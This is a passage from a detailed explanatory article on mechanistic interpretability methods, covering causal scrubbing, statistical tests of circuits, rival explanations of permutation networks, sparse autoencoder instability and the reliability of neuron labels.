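The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small diagram of computations and matches each one to a part of the network. Redwood Research's example is a network that takes three numbers as input. The hypothesis is that part A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, a later part D computes whether at least one of them is, and part C is irrelevant. If the hypothesis is correct, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since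 the first number is greater than 3 in both, and C's activation can come from any input.

The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each part it picks a random input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and takes the activation from there. It makes all the swaps in the same run, so a single prediction may combine pieces of dozens of inputs. The result is usually a share of performance recovered:

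(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model).

L is the loss, which measures how bad the predictions are, and L_random is the loss after shuffling the right answers among the inputs. A correct and complete hypothesis should recover about 100%.

Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to test an explanation of induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If "Vernon Dursley" appears in a text and "Vernon" comes up again later, an induction head finds the word that followed it last time and predicts "Dursley". *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that a simple version of this explanation, similar to one Olsson and colleagues published in 2022, explained only 35% of the loss in a two-layer model. The head used more information than the explanation included. Redwood Research revised the hypothesis to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, to let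 through more information from the current position, and to account for three earlier heads that attend to repeated tokens. The revised hypothesis explained 89%. The original idea was therefore a useful start but incomplete, at least for this small model.

Alexandre Variengien, one of Wang's co-authors, later applied causal scrubbing to the indirect object circuit. The scrubbed model recovered 50% of the logit difference when all the neurons could take part, and 22% in a stricter version that kept only direct interactions between the circuit's heads. Variengien attributes the gap from the original faithfulness score of 87% to the harsher effect of resampling and the stricter treatment of paths. In the original test, a name mover could receive information from an induction head by a route outside the circuit, which scrubbing blocks. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than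 the faithfulness score had suggested, but not bad enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims.

A hypothesis can also pass the test and be wrong. Redwood Research describes several ways this can happen:

- The test can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data, like "doctor" and "male" in the earlier translation example.
- A hypothesis may leave out components that hold a behaviour back, such as the negative name movers. Scrubbing then disables them, and the improvement can hide the loss from other omissions.
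- Swapping two correlated activations independently can make their errors partly cancel, so the scrubbed model may do better than it should.

The loss is also an average, so if scrubbing improves predictions on half the inputs and worsens them equally on the other half, the hypothesis appears to explain everything.

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* also raises the problem of distinguishing hypotheses whose outputs match on every input. One commenter replied that the test can still distinguish two sorting algorithms if the hypothesis spells out their intermediate steps. A hypothesis with a single box marked "sorts the list" would fit both.

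The percentages are hard to interpret even when nothing has gone wrong. In a small network that checks whether parentheses balance, Redwood Research's most detailed hypothesis recovered 72% of the performance. But its loss was 1.22, which is worse than the 0.57 from always guessing the overall proportion of balanced sequences. The 72% looks good because the scale's zero point is a network that is confidently wrong. One of the method's authors wrote a few months later that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret such numbers. In a later review, an author said that the results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research, and that few others had adopted the method, partly because it makes explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

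### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A score of 87% would mean little if most circuits of the same size scored 85%. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore developed statistical tests and applied them to six circuits, two of them in compiled transformers. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the inputs and worse on the other half.
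- **Independence.** With the circuit knocked out, the remaining network's score should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

The compiled circuits passed all three tests, but the indirect object circuit failed all three. The indirect object circuit beat the full model on only 24% of sentences. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its edges, and about half the edges of a circuit that compares years, with little effect on faithfulness. Among the circuits from trained networks, an induction circuit in a small model did best, passing the tests for independence and minimality.

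Failing the equivalence test is only weak evidence against a circuit, because the test ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored 1% below the model on every sentence would fail, while one that scored far too high on half of the sentences and far too low on the rest would pass. The independence test has a different weakness. A circuit passes it when the data show no significant relationship, which is more likely with a small sample, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real relationship.

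The indirect object circuit did much better in the looser tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and knocking it out did more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size. However, when Shi and colleagues ablated by swapping in activations from altered sentences, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. They conclude that knockout damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality. The 26 heads are clearly not an arbitrary selection, but they leave out some of the mechanism and include unnecessary parts.

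### Circuits that change with the sample

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Newer studies often use automatic finders such as EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of every edge. Patching each edge on each sentence would take too long, so EAP-IG multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. It averages the gradient over several points between the original and altered inputs. It then averages the estimates over the sentences and keeps the most important edges.

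Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits depend on the sample used to find them. They made 100 new datasets by picking sentences at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and ran the circuit-finding method on each. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 edges each, with 15 in common, score 15/25 = 0.6.

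| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Share of inputs where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled sentences | 0.56 | 44% |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.56 means they share about 72% of their edges, and 0.80 means about 89%. Oddly, resampling reduces this overlap more than new data does. One likely reason is that a resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the original sentences, some repeated, so it carries less information. The rows are also not fully comparable, because Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts for only two of their three tasks.

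Some of the instability comes from the model rather than the circuit-finding method. Méloux and colleagues also measured the edges' effects in GPT-2 small exactly, by patching. An edge's effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. With the faster gradient estimates, the variation was often larger than the average.

Drawing another sample of the same sentences leaves the question unchanged, so the resulting variation can't be defended by saying that different scores answer different questions. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index under resampling is above 0.8. They accept that there may be a stable core among the changing edges, since the index gives marginal and crucial edges equal weight. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* offers an improved finder, CEAP, that substantially reduces the variation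 from resampling. For variation from rephrasing, the paper argues that differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits in the model. If so, a finder that returned the same circuit for every wording would be wrong.

The finder's settings also matter. On the name task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven settings produced circuits of 3 to 12 edges that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs. There is little reason to expect circuits this poor to be stable. The result on the year-comparison task is more troubling, because circuits with similar errors had few edges in common. Six of the seven settings gave circuits with an error of 19% or 20%, but two of these circuits, with 28 and 10 edges, shared only three edges (an index of 0.086).

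## When several explanations fit the same network

Two circuits that share only three edges can fit a model equally well, so a good fit doesn't show which one describes the model. Researchers had already argued about this problem in 2019, over the use of attention weights as explanations.

### The dispute over attention weights

The networks in this dispute were mostly recurrent, which means they read a text word by word and compute a vector for each word. An attention layer gives each word a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The prediction then depends on the weighted average of the vectors. Researchers often coloured the words, using darker shades for higher weights, and took the darkest words as the reasons for the prediction.

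Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading by changing only the attention weights of a trained network. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high attention weight. Moving the attention to quite different words, chiefly "was", left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. For text classification, they searched for the attention weights furthest from the original ones that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, and found very different weights for many texts in every dataset.

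Different weights on the same words can produce the same score. Suppose three words have values of 2, 4 and 3, and the score is their weighted sum. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a score of 3, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that alternative weights were bound to exist, because an average film review in the data had 179 words and the output was a single number. Their main objection, headed "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity", was that attention weights offer one explanation of a prediction, and a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had set the weights separately for each text, and nobody had shown that a trained network would produce such weights by itself.

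Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, one of these networks had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69. So rival networks do exist, but their attention weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts.

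They next used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an adversary's weights. The original weights evidently pick out informative words, which is some evidence that they aren't arbitrary. But the first network may not have relied on the words that help the second.

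Later work has not settled the question. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports difficulty drawing conclusions from the trained adversaries, because they must repeat the original model's mistakes, which severely limits the weights they can learn. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) reports that when adversarial weights keep the prediction close to the original, the "effective" part of the weights also stays close. Some of the rival explanations may therefore differ only in ways that don't affect the output.

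### What it takes to single out an explanation

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence, together with stated assumptions, rules out all rival explanations. Lack of identifiability is a different problem from the instability of circuits under resampling. More data of the same kind reduces sampling error, but it can't separate two explanations that agree on all such data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of a problem familiar from the completeness test, where two routes are each sufficient to produce the output. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. There are four possible circuits. A circuit's prediction is what the network outputs when the units outside that circuit stay at 0.

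| Circuit | Fits on ordinary inputs | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | No | 0 | 0 |
| A only | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B only | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| *The network itself* | | *1* | *1* |

Three of the four circuits are perfectly faithful on ordinary inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no rule that treats the two units alike can break the tie. The interventions in the last two columns favour the circuit with both units, because only that circuit predicts both results. The number of faithful circuits grows quickly with redundancy. With ten copies of X instead of two, 1,023 of the 1,024 possible circuits would be faithful and ten would tie as the smallest.

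Several explanations can fit the same network when it has two routes that are each sufficient for the behaviour. The remedy is then to intervene in more ways. With a probe or sparse autoencoder, rival explanations may also arise because many possible solutions fit the data. The usual remedy in that case is to restrict which solutions count, for instance by allowing only simple probes.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to check every candidate. They tried the field's two main strategies. One finds a circuit and then interprets it, and the other starts from an algorithm and searches for activations that match it. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*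 reports that many incompatible circuits remained even among those that were both faithful and minimal. Tiny networks may exaggerate the problem, since a logic function of two bits has only four possible inputs with which to tell rivals apart, but a large network has far more candidate circuits.

### Two accounts of how networks multiply permutations

The most thoroughly examined dispute of this kind concerns networks that combine permutations. Five items can be reordered in 120 ways, called permutations. Applying one permutation after another gives a permutation called their product, and the 120 permutations form a group under this operation. The network receives two permutations, a and b, and must output the product ab, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

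The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron adds two numbers, one that depends on *a* and one that depends on *b*, and replaces a negative total with zero. It then raises or lowers the scores of the 120 possible answers in proportion to the result.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with group representations. A representation replaces every permutation with a matrix, in such a way that multiplying the matrices corresponds to multiplying the permutations. The simplest one is a 5 × 5 table of zeros and ones that records where each item goes. According to this account, the network works in three steps:

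1. It looks up the matrices for a and b.
2. It multiplies them to get the matrix for ab.
3. It scores each candidate answer c by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes c and adding up the diagonal entries, a sum called the trace.

For the 5 × 5 tables, the trace counts the items that end up where they started. If c is the right answer, undoing it puts all five items back, so the trace is 5, the maximum. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used a 4 × 4 version, whose trace is always one lower. It also used a representation that records only whether a permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps.

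Scores calculated from these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits. Using only the calculated part of the logits reduced the test loss by 70%. The weights that read the inputs consisted almost entirely of entries from the same two representations. Chughtai and colleagues also reported that they could extract the matrix for ab from the neurons' activations, and that removing the parts their algorithm requires destroyed performance.

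In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied this setup but concluded instead that a neuron helps determine whether the product belongs to a particular coset. A coset is one of the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, the 24 permutations that move item 1 to place 5 form a coset.

The product moves item 1 to place 5 only if one permutation moves item 1 to some place k and the other moves whatever is in place k to place 5. The first of these moves gives the neuron an input of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for k = 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 respectively, and the other gives an input of the same size and opposite sign. If item 1 goes to place 2 and the item in place 2 goes to place 5, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. If the item in place 4 goes to place 5 instead, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, so the neuron is active and lowers the scores of all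 answers that move item 1 to place 5. When the total is negative, the neuron outputs zero, so the network needs further neurons with the signs reversed. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of an item and a place apply is enough to identify the product.

### Why the outputs could not decide

Both accounts predict similar output scores. Suppose a wrong answer c sends two of the five items to the same places as ab does. Undoing c after ab then leaves two items in place, so the 5 × 5 trace is 2. The permutations ab and c also share exactly two of the 25 cosets of the form "moves item i to place j". The number of shared cosets equals the trace, so the close match between the logits and the traces supports both accounts equally.

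Stander and colleagues looked for evidence that would favour one explanation over the others. They studied 228 networks that multiplied permutations of five or six items. More than 99% of the neurons had inputs that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and for most of these neurons the variation within cosets was almost zero. In 126 of 128 networks for five items, removing the few neurons without this property did not affect accuracy. Stander and colleagues found no sign of a table of matrices or of matrix multiplication, except for the odd-or-even representation, where the "matrices" are 1 and −1.

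Stander and colleagues also intervened on the network. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution should stop the numbers from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both signs should not hurt accuracy, which stayed at 100%. In another test, they made every neuron output the absolute value of its total. If the neurons work by detecting cancellation, this should help, because a single neuron can then detect every mismatch. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argued that the representation account does not predict this improvement.

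The exchange was friendly. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of causing offence.

### What each account had missed

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024; not the Wu and colleagues who defended DAS) found a structure that connects the two accounts. The 4 × 4 matrices act on a four-dimensional space containing five equally spaced points, and each matrix rearranges these points just as its permutation rearranges the five items. The five numbers that a neuron uses for k = 1 to 5 are the positions of these points along a single direction.

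The new structure explains both earlier observations. The neuron's inputs come from the matrices of one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. They are also the same for all permutations that move a given point to the same place, which is the coset pattern. Wu and colleagues proved that any set of inputs with both properties must have this structure, so for a single neuron, the two earlier teams had each described part of it.

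The representation account was incomplete because Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how neurons that only add two numbers and replace negative totals with zero could produce a matrix product. The coset account was also incomplete. Many sets of numbers cancel at the right moments, but some of them would also come close to cancelling at the wrong ones. Stander and colleagues had not explained why the network ends up with a set that avoids this, how exactly the neurons should change the scores, or why each neuron uses only one representation.

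In the new account, a complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of points, and all the neurons use the same direction. Five points therefore require 5² = 25 neurons. This explains why, in the earlier data, networks learn the second four-dimensional representation of permutations of five items much less often than the first, although its matrices are the same size. The smallest set of points that the second representation's matrices swap among themselves has ten members, so a circuit would need 10² = 100 neurons.

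Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. A program takes the network's weights and an explanation, builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the real network can deviate from it. If the deviation is too small to change the answer, the real network must be right. This lets the program guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying all 14,400 questions. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, but it is then weak.

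The new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks. The calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every question. But the guarantee was 0% for about half of the networks. Many of these differed from the explanation, for example because their neurons did not all use the same direction. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks, even though all 100 show both of the patterns that the earlier teams reported.

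A proof based on cosets alone guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence against the coset account, because they had to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a calculation and may have been too pessimistic. Their other check is more damaging to the account. They repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. Passing these interventions therefore did little to confirm the coset account, although failing them could have refuted it.

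In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this dispute as their leading example of why the field needs better auditing. They describe the first two accounts as partly correct but impossible to compare because of their methods. The accounts were more comparable than that, since both teams studied the same task with the same type of network. Each team found a real pattern but mistook it for the whole algorithm.

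### Matching a network to almost any algorithm

In causal abstraction, the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The researcher proposes a map from each of the algorithm's variables to the part of the activations thought to store it. To test the map, the researcher replaces those activations with ones from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange-intervention accuracy. DAS, the search method described earlier, searches only for linear maps.

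A perfect score doesn't show that the network has computed the variable. A network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, could have a layer that only copies them. One algorithm for this task adds x and y first, and another adds y and z first. To find x + y in the copying layer, we can describe the layer by x + y, x and z, which together determine the original numbers. If we take x + y from a run on (1, 1, 9) and put it into a run on (3, 4, 5), the sum becomes 2 while x stays 3 and z stays 5, so y becomes −1 and the network outputs 3 − 1 + 5 = 7. The first algorithm also predicts (1 + 1) + 5 = 7. The predictions match for every pair of inputs, and the same method works for y + z, so both algorithms get a perfect score on a layer that has not added anything.

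This map is linear, and the problem becomes much worse with unrestricted nonlinear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a suitable nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that activations at each layer can lead to every possible output. A sufficiently powerful map can then recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself and produce new activations that lead to the algorithm's output. In an experiment on the indirect object task, such maps reached a perfect score on randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task.

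The result means that conclusions from studies using linear maps rest on an assumption about how networks store information, since the definition of causal abstraction does not require linear maps. It doesn't refute those studies. If some variables are stored nonlinearly, a linear search will miss them, but a more powerful search may itself supply the computation that researchers then attribute to the network. As with probes, comparing against random networks helps show how much the search contributes.

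### Dictionaries that change with size and seed

Describing a sparse autoencoder's features as the units in which a model represents things raises the question of identifiability. Lin and Liu recount that Leask and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from a larger one into a smaller one. About a third of the larger autoencoder's features were absent from the smaller one. Features from the larger autoencoder could also break down into combinations of features from the smaller one.

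An invented example shows how dictionary size can have this effect. Suppose a model's activations represent objects with one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, and each colour and shape has its own direction of length 1, at right angles to the others. A dictionary with 20 features can rebuild every object from its colour and its shape. A blue square needs two features with a value of 1 each, so the penalty that keeps features sparse is proportional to 2. A dictionary with 100 features has room for "blue square" as a single feature. Its direction is the diagonal between blue and square, and its value is √2, so the penalty is proportional to about 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, so the combined features give a lower training loss whenever the dictionary has room for them.

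Lin and Liu go further and argue that without a canonical set of features, the decomposition is arbitrary up to rotation. That is too strong, because the sparsity penalty does distinguish between rotations. If an activation has a value of 1 along one feature's direction, the penalty is proportional to 1. If that feature and a second one are rotated by 45 degrees, the same activation needs both, at 0.71 each, and the penalty rises to 1.41 times as much. The training objective therefore rules out many alternative decompositions, but which ones it favours depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses.

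The result also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features each had only 30% of their features in common. A researcher who finds a feature in one dictionary can't assume that a second training run would produce it. Features that recur across seeds are more likely to reflect something in the model. But recurrence isn't proof, since every large dictionary in the example above could learn "blue square" for the same reason.

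### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention applies more widely. A network may have several true explanations, just as we can describe a computer program in terms of its source code or in terms of electrical currents. The permutation networks support this view, because the representation and coset patterns were both real. Likewise, a dictionary with "blue" and "square" and one with "blue square" can both be accurate.

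The defence that two explanations describe the same network at different levels works only when they are compatible. "A alone produces the output" and "B alone produces the output" are incompatible because they predict different results when someone forces A to 1. Both are also wrong about the network with two copies. An engineer who believed the first and removed A to stop the behaviour would find that it continued. If no possible experiment on the network would distinguish two explanations, choosing between them matters little. If some experiment would, researchers should either run it or state plainly that the rival explanation remains open. Jain and Wallace made a similar point when they conceded that a prediction might have several plausible explanations but maintained that the model should then highlight all of them.

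Preferring the simplest explanation is reasonable but doesn't always help, as the tie between A and B shows. Insisting that the network must be running one particular algorithm doesn't help either. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, anyone who wants to recover the one true algorithm especially needs evidence that singles it out. In the paper's view, researchers may choose which questions an explanation should answer, but the best answer is then a matter of fact. When several explanations do equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For the network with two copies, ordinary inputs would justify saying that either unit is sufficient.

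Even if a paper states its assumptions, as Lin and Liu want, finding the right experiment can be hard. The small network's designers knew where the copies were, so they could tell the circuits apart by forcing A or B to 1. In a language model, redundant routes may operate only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal them.

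## Whether a neuron or feature means what its label says

After choosing a set of units, such as neurons or the features of one sparse autoencoder, researchers give each unit a label, such as "car" or "text about tax law". Later conclusions about what the network is doing depend on those labels being right.

### How units get their labels

The oldest method is to run many texts or images through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate the unit, and examine the top twenty or so. For image networks, researchers also use feature visualisation, in which an optimiser adjusts an image until it activates the unit as strongly as possible.

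Reading examples by hand is too slow for large models, so in 2023 a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote an explanation of what activated it. A model then used the explanation to guess the neuron's activations on other passages, and the team scored the explanation by how well the guesses matched the real activations. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

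A label predicts when the unit will be active, so it can be wrong in two ways:

- **Precision** is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the unit is active.
- **Recall** is the share of the unit's activations that the label covers.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 10,000 tokens are dates, and that a neuron labelled "dates" is active on 150 of them and on 250 other tokens. As a prediction of when the neuron is active, the label has a precision of 150/200, or 75%, and a recall of 150/400, or 37.5%. Some papers instead treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, which swaps precision and recall. If dates cause the strongest activations, the top twenty examples will all be dates, and the label will look perfect to anyone who checks only those examples.

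*Curve Detectors*, an early study of the image classifier InceptionV1, checked whether curve-detecting neurons had a second function by classifying images that activated them at different strengths. It found that weak activations came from edges and angles, which resemble curves, and concluded that any second function would have to be rare.

### Labels that change with the texts

A label can also be accurate on one collection of texts but not on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most activated a given BERT neuron in each of four datasets, including Wikipedia and questions from Quora. The top sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but those from another shared a different one, so a researcher who used only one dataset would have been confident in a wrong label.

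Bolukbasi and colleagues blame this partly on the narrow range of sentences in any one dataset. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of a score for history and a score for cooking. In an encyclopaedia with little about food, the sentences that activate it most will all be about history, while on a recipe site they will all be about cooking. A label based on either source would be incomplete, and more sentences from the same source wouldn't reveal the mistake. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing labels on several datasets.

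Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL in two ways. The observational test checks both precision and recall, meaning whether the neuron is active only on texts that fit the label and on all of them. The interventional test checks whether the neuron has a causal role in representing the labelled concept. If it does, replacing its activation with one from a text where the concept differs should change the model's output to match that text.

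Even the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates in the first test and little or no causal effect in the second. The first result is more damaging, because a neuron may fail the second test when other neurons carry the same information, and its label could still correctly describe when it is active.

### Features that skip cases

Sparse autoencoders were supposed to produce units that are easier to label, but they introduce a new error, in which a feature can fail to activate on inputs that its label covers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked for features that respond to the first letter of a word. One feature of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" activated instead and had absorbed the information about the first letter.

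The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the model's activation on "short" is the sum of a direction for "starts with S" and a direction for everything else about the word. As with "blue square" earlier, a single feature along the diagonal between them incurs a smaller penalty than two separate features. The penalty is smaller only if the S feature doesn't activate on "short", so training produces that exception.

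The rebuilt activation is perfect with or without absorption. The top examples don't reveal the problem, because every word that activates the S feature does start with S. The label therefore has perfect recall, but its precision is lower because absorbed words start with S without activating the feature. If, to use invented numbers, 300 of every 1,000 words starting with S are absorbed, precision is 70%.

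Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in hundreds of autoencoders and found that changing their size or sparsity was not enough to remove it. It can arise whenever one concept is a special case of another. Someone using a "deception" feature to detect deception might therefore miss a common kind that has its own feature.

### The neuron for cats and cars

Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because many neurons seemed impossible to label. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* gives the usual interpretation, that the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it".

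Superposition is the usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things. A network could combine features that rarely occur together, because they would seldom interfere. The combinations would then be arbitrary, so a researcher who knew that a neuron responds to cats could infer almost nothing about what else it responds to.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread this evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. It criticises a view he helped create, as he co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), which introduced superposition through a circuit in InceptionV1, and started OpenAI's neuron-labelling project.

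Cammarata now believes that 4e:55 detects a V shape. According to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese article about the essay, fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water also activate the neuron strongly, while soft, round shapes usually suppress it. On this reading, the old label named two kinds of object that contain the shape, rather than the shape itself.

He blames the mistake partly on feature visualisation. According to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, another Chinese account, ImageNet has so many pictures of cats and dogs that the optimiser tends to add whiskers and fur to the images it produces. As a result, researchers mistook a shape detector for an animal detector.

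The circuit in *Zoom In* seemed to spread a car feature across a set of unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that this circuit was "the only one I ever saw". According to 雷峰网, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which can be cars as well as dogs.

### Better architectures and fewer neurons

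When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. When he retrains the original architecture, the deep layers are still messy, which he attributes to design faults that later architectures corrected. With those improvements, and no change in model size or training data, he finds 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. The improved network remained broadly legible across a 300-fold range of sizes.

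This comparison is good evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't make the old layer messy. It is weaker evidence that anyone misread the old layer, since the clean neurons belong to a different network. A cleaner layer can also be misleading. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an earlier architecture change that raised from 35% to 60% the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation, but that may have hidden other features and made them even harder to interpret.

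To test what happens when neurons are scarce, a second experiment by Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. According to 雷峰网, all ten neurons had clear but broader roles, rather than the arbitrary mixtures expected if networks respond to scarcity by packing in unrelated features. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at particular angles.

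That counts against the idea that networks always use arbitrary mixtures when they are short of neurons. But it is a weak test of superposition, which should mainly affect features that rarely occur together. Curves appear in almost every photograph, so combining them with something unrelated would cause constant interference. A layer full of rare features, such as names or particular facts, would be a better test.

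In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found curve detectors at angles that no single neuron seemed to cover. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. By contrast, 雷峰网 reports that Cammarata found autoencoder features that responded to a range several times as broad as the original neurons did. Both could be right about the features they examined.

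### Neurons that branch

Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining neurons that seem to have several jobs result from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one job and extends it step by step to related cases during training. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy" and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would call the neuron polysemantic.

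In language models such as Qwen3-32B, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, which adds the neuron's fixed vector to the residual stream or subtracts it. Each sign is called a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

These figures depend heavily on how one counts. A neuron that responds to chess when positive and to tax law when negative would count as two clean poles, although earlier researchers might have called it polysemantic. Cammarata also describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines, so the number of topics it responds to depends on the activation threshold and on what one regards as a single topic. He acknowledges all this and says he included a score mainly because early readers felt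 lost without one.

The contrast with the 1.7% from 2023 is less dramatic than it looks. The older figure is the share of neurons whose activations GPT-4's explanations predicted well, while the newer one is a judgement about how many functions a pole has. The models and tools also differed.

### The follow-up measurements

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more detailed results in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many blocks of neurons called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the chosen experts' activations and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

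This suggests that researchers can ignore most weak activations, which are the hardest to label. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the 7.8% figure excludes a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%.

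inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. These are the results for the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models:

| | Gemma 3, 270M parameters | Gemma 3, 27B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons needed per token | 37.9% | 21.5% |
| Number of neurons needed per token | about 14,000 | about 286,000 |

As models grow, the share of neurons that someone would have to read to explain a single token falls, but the number rises about twentyfold. Sparsity also doesn't show whether each of those neurons has a single meaning, because the superposition hypothesis also predicts that each neuron is inactive most of the time, which would let unrelated features share it.

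### What the new label tests measure

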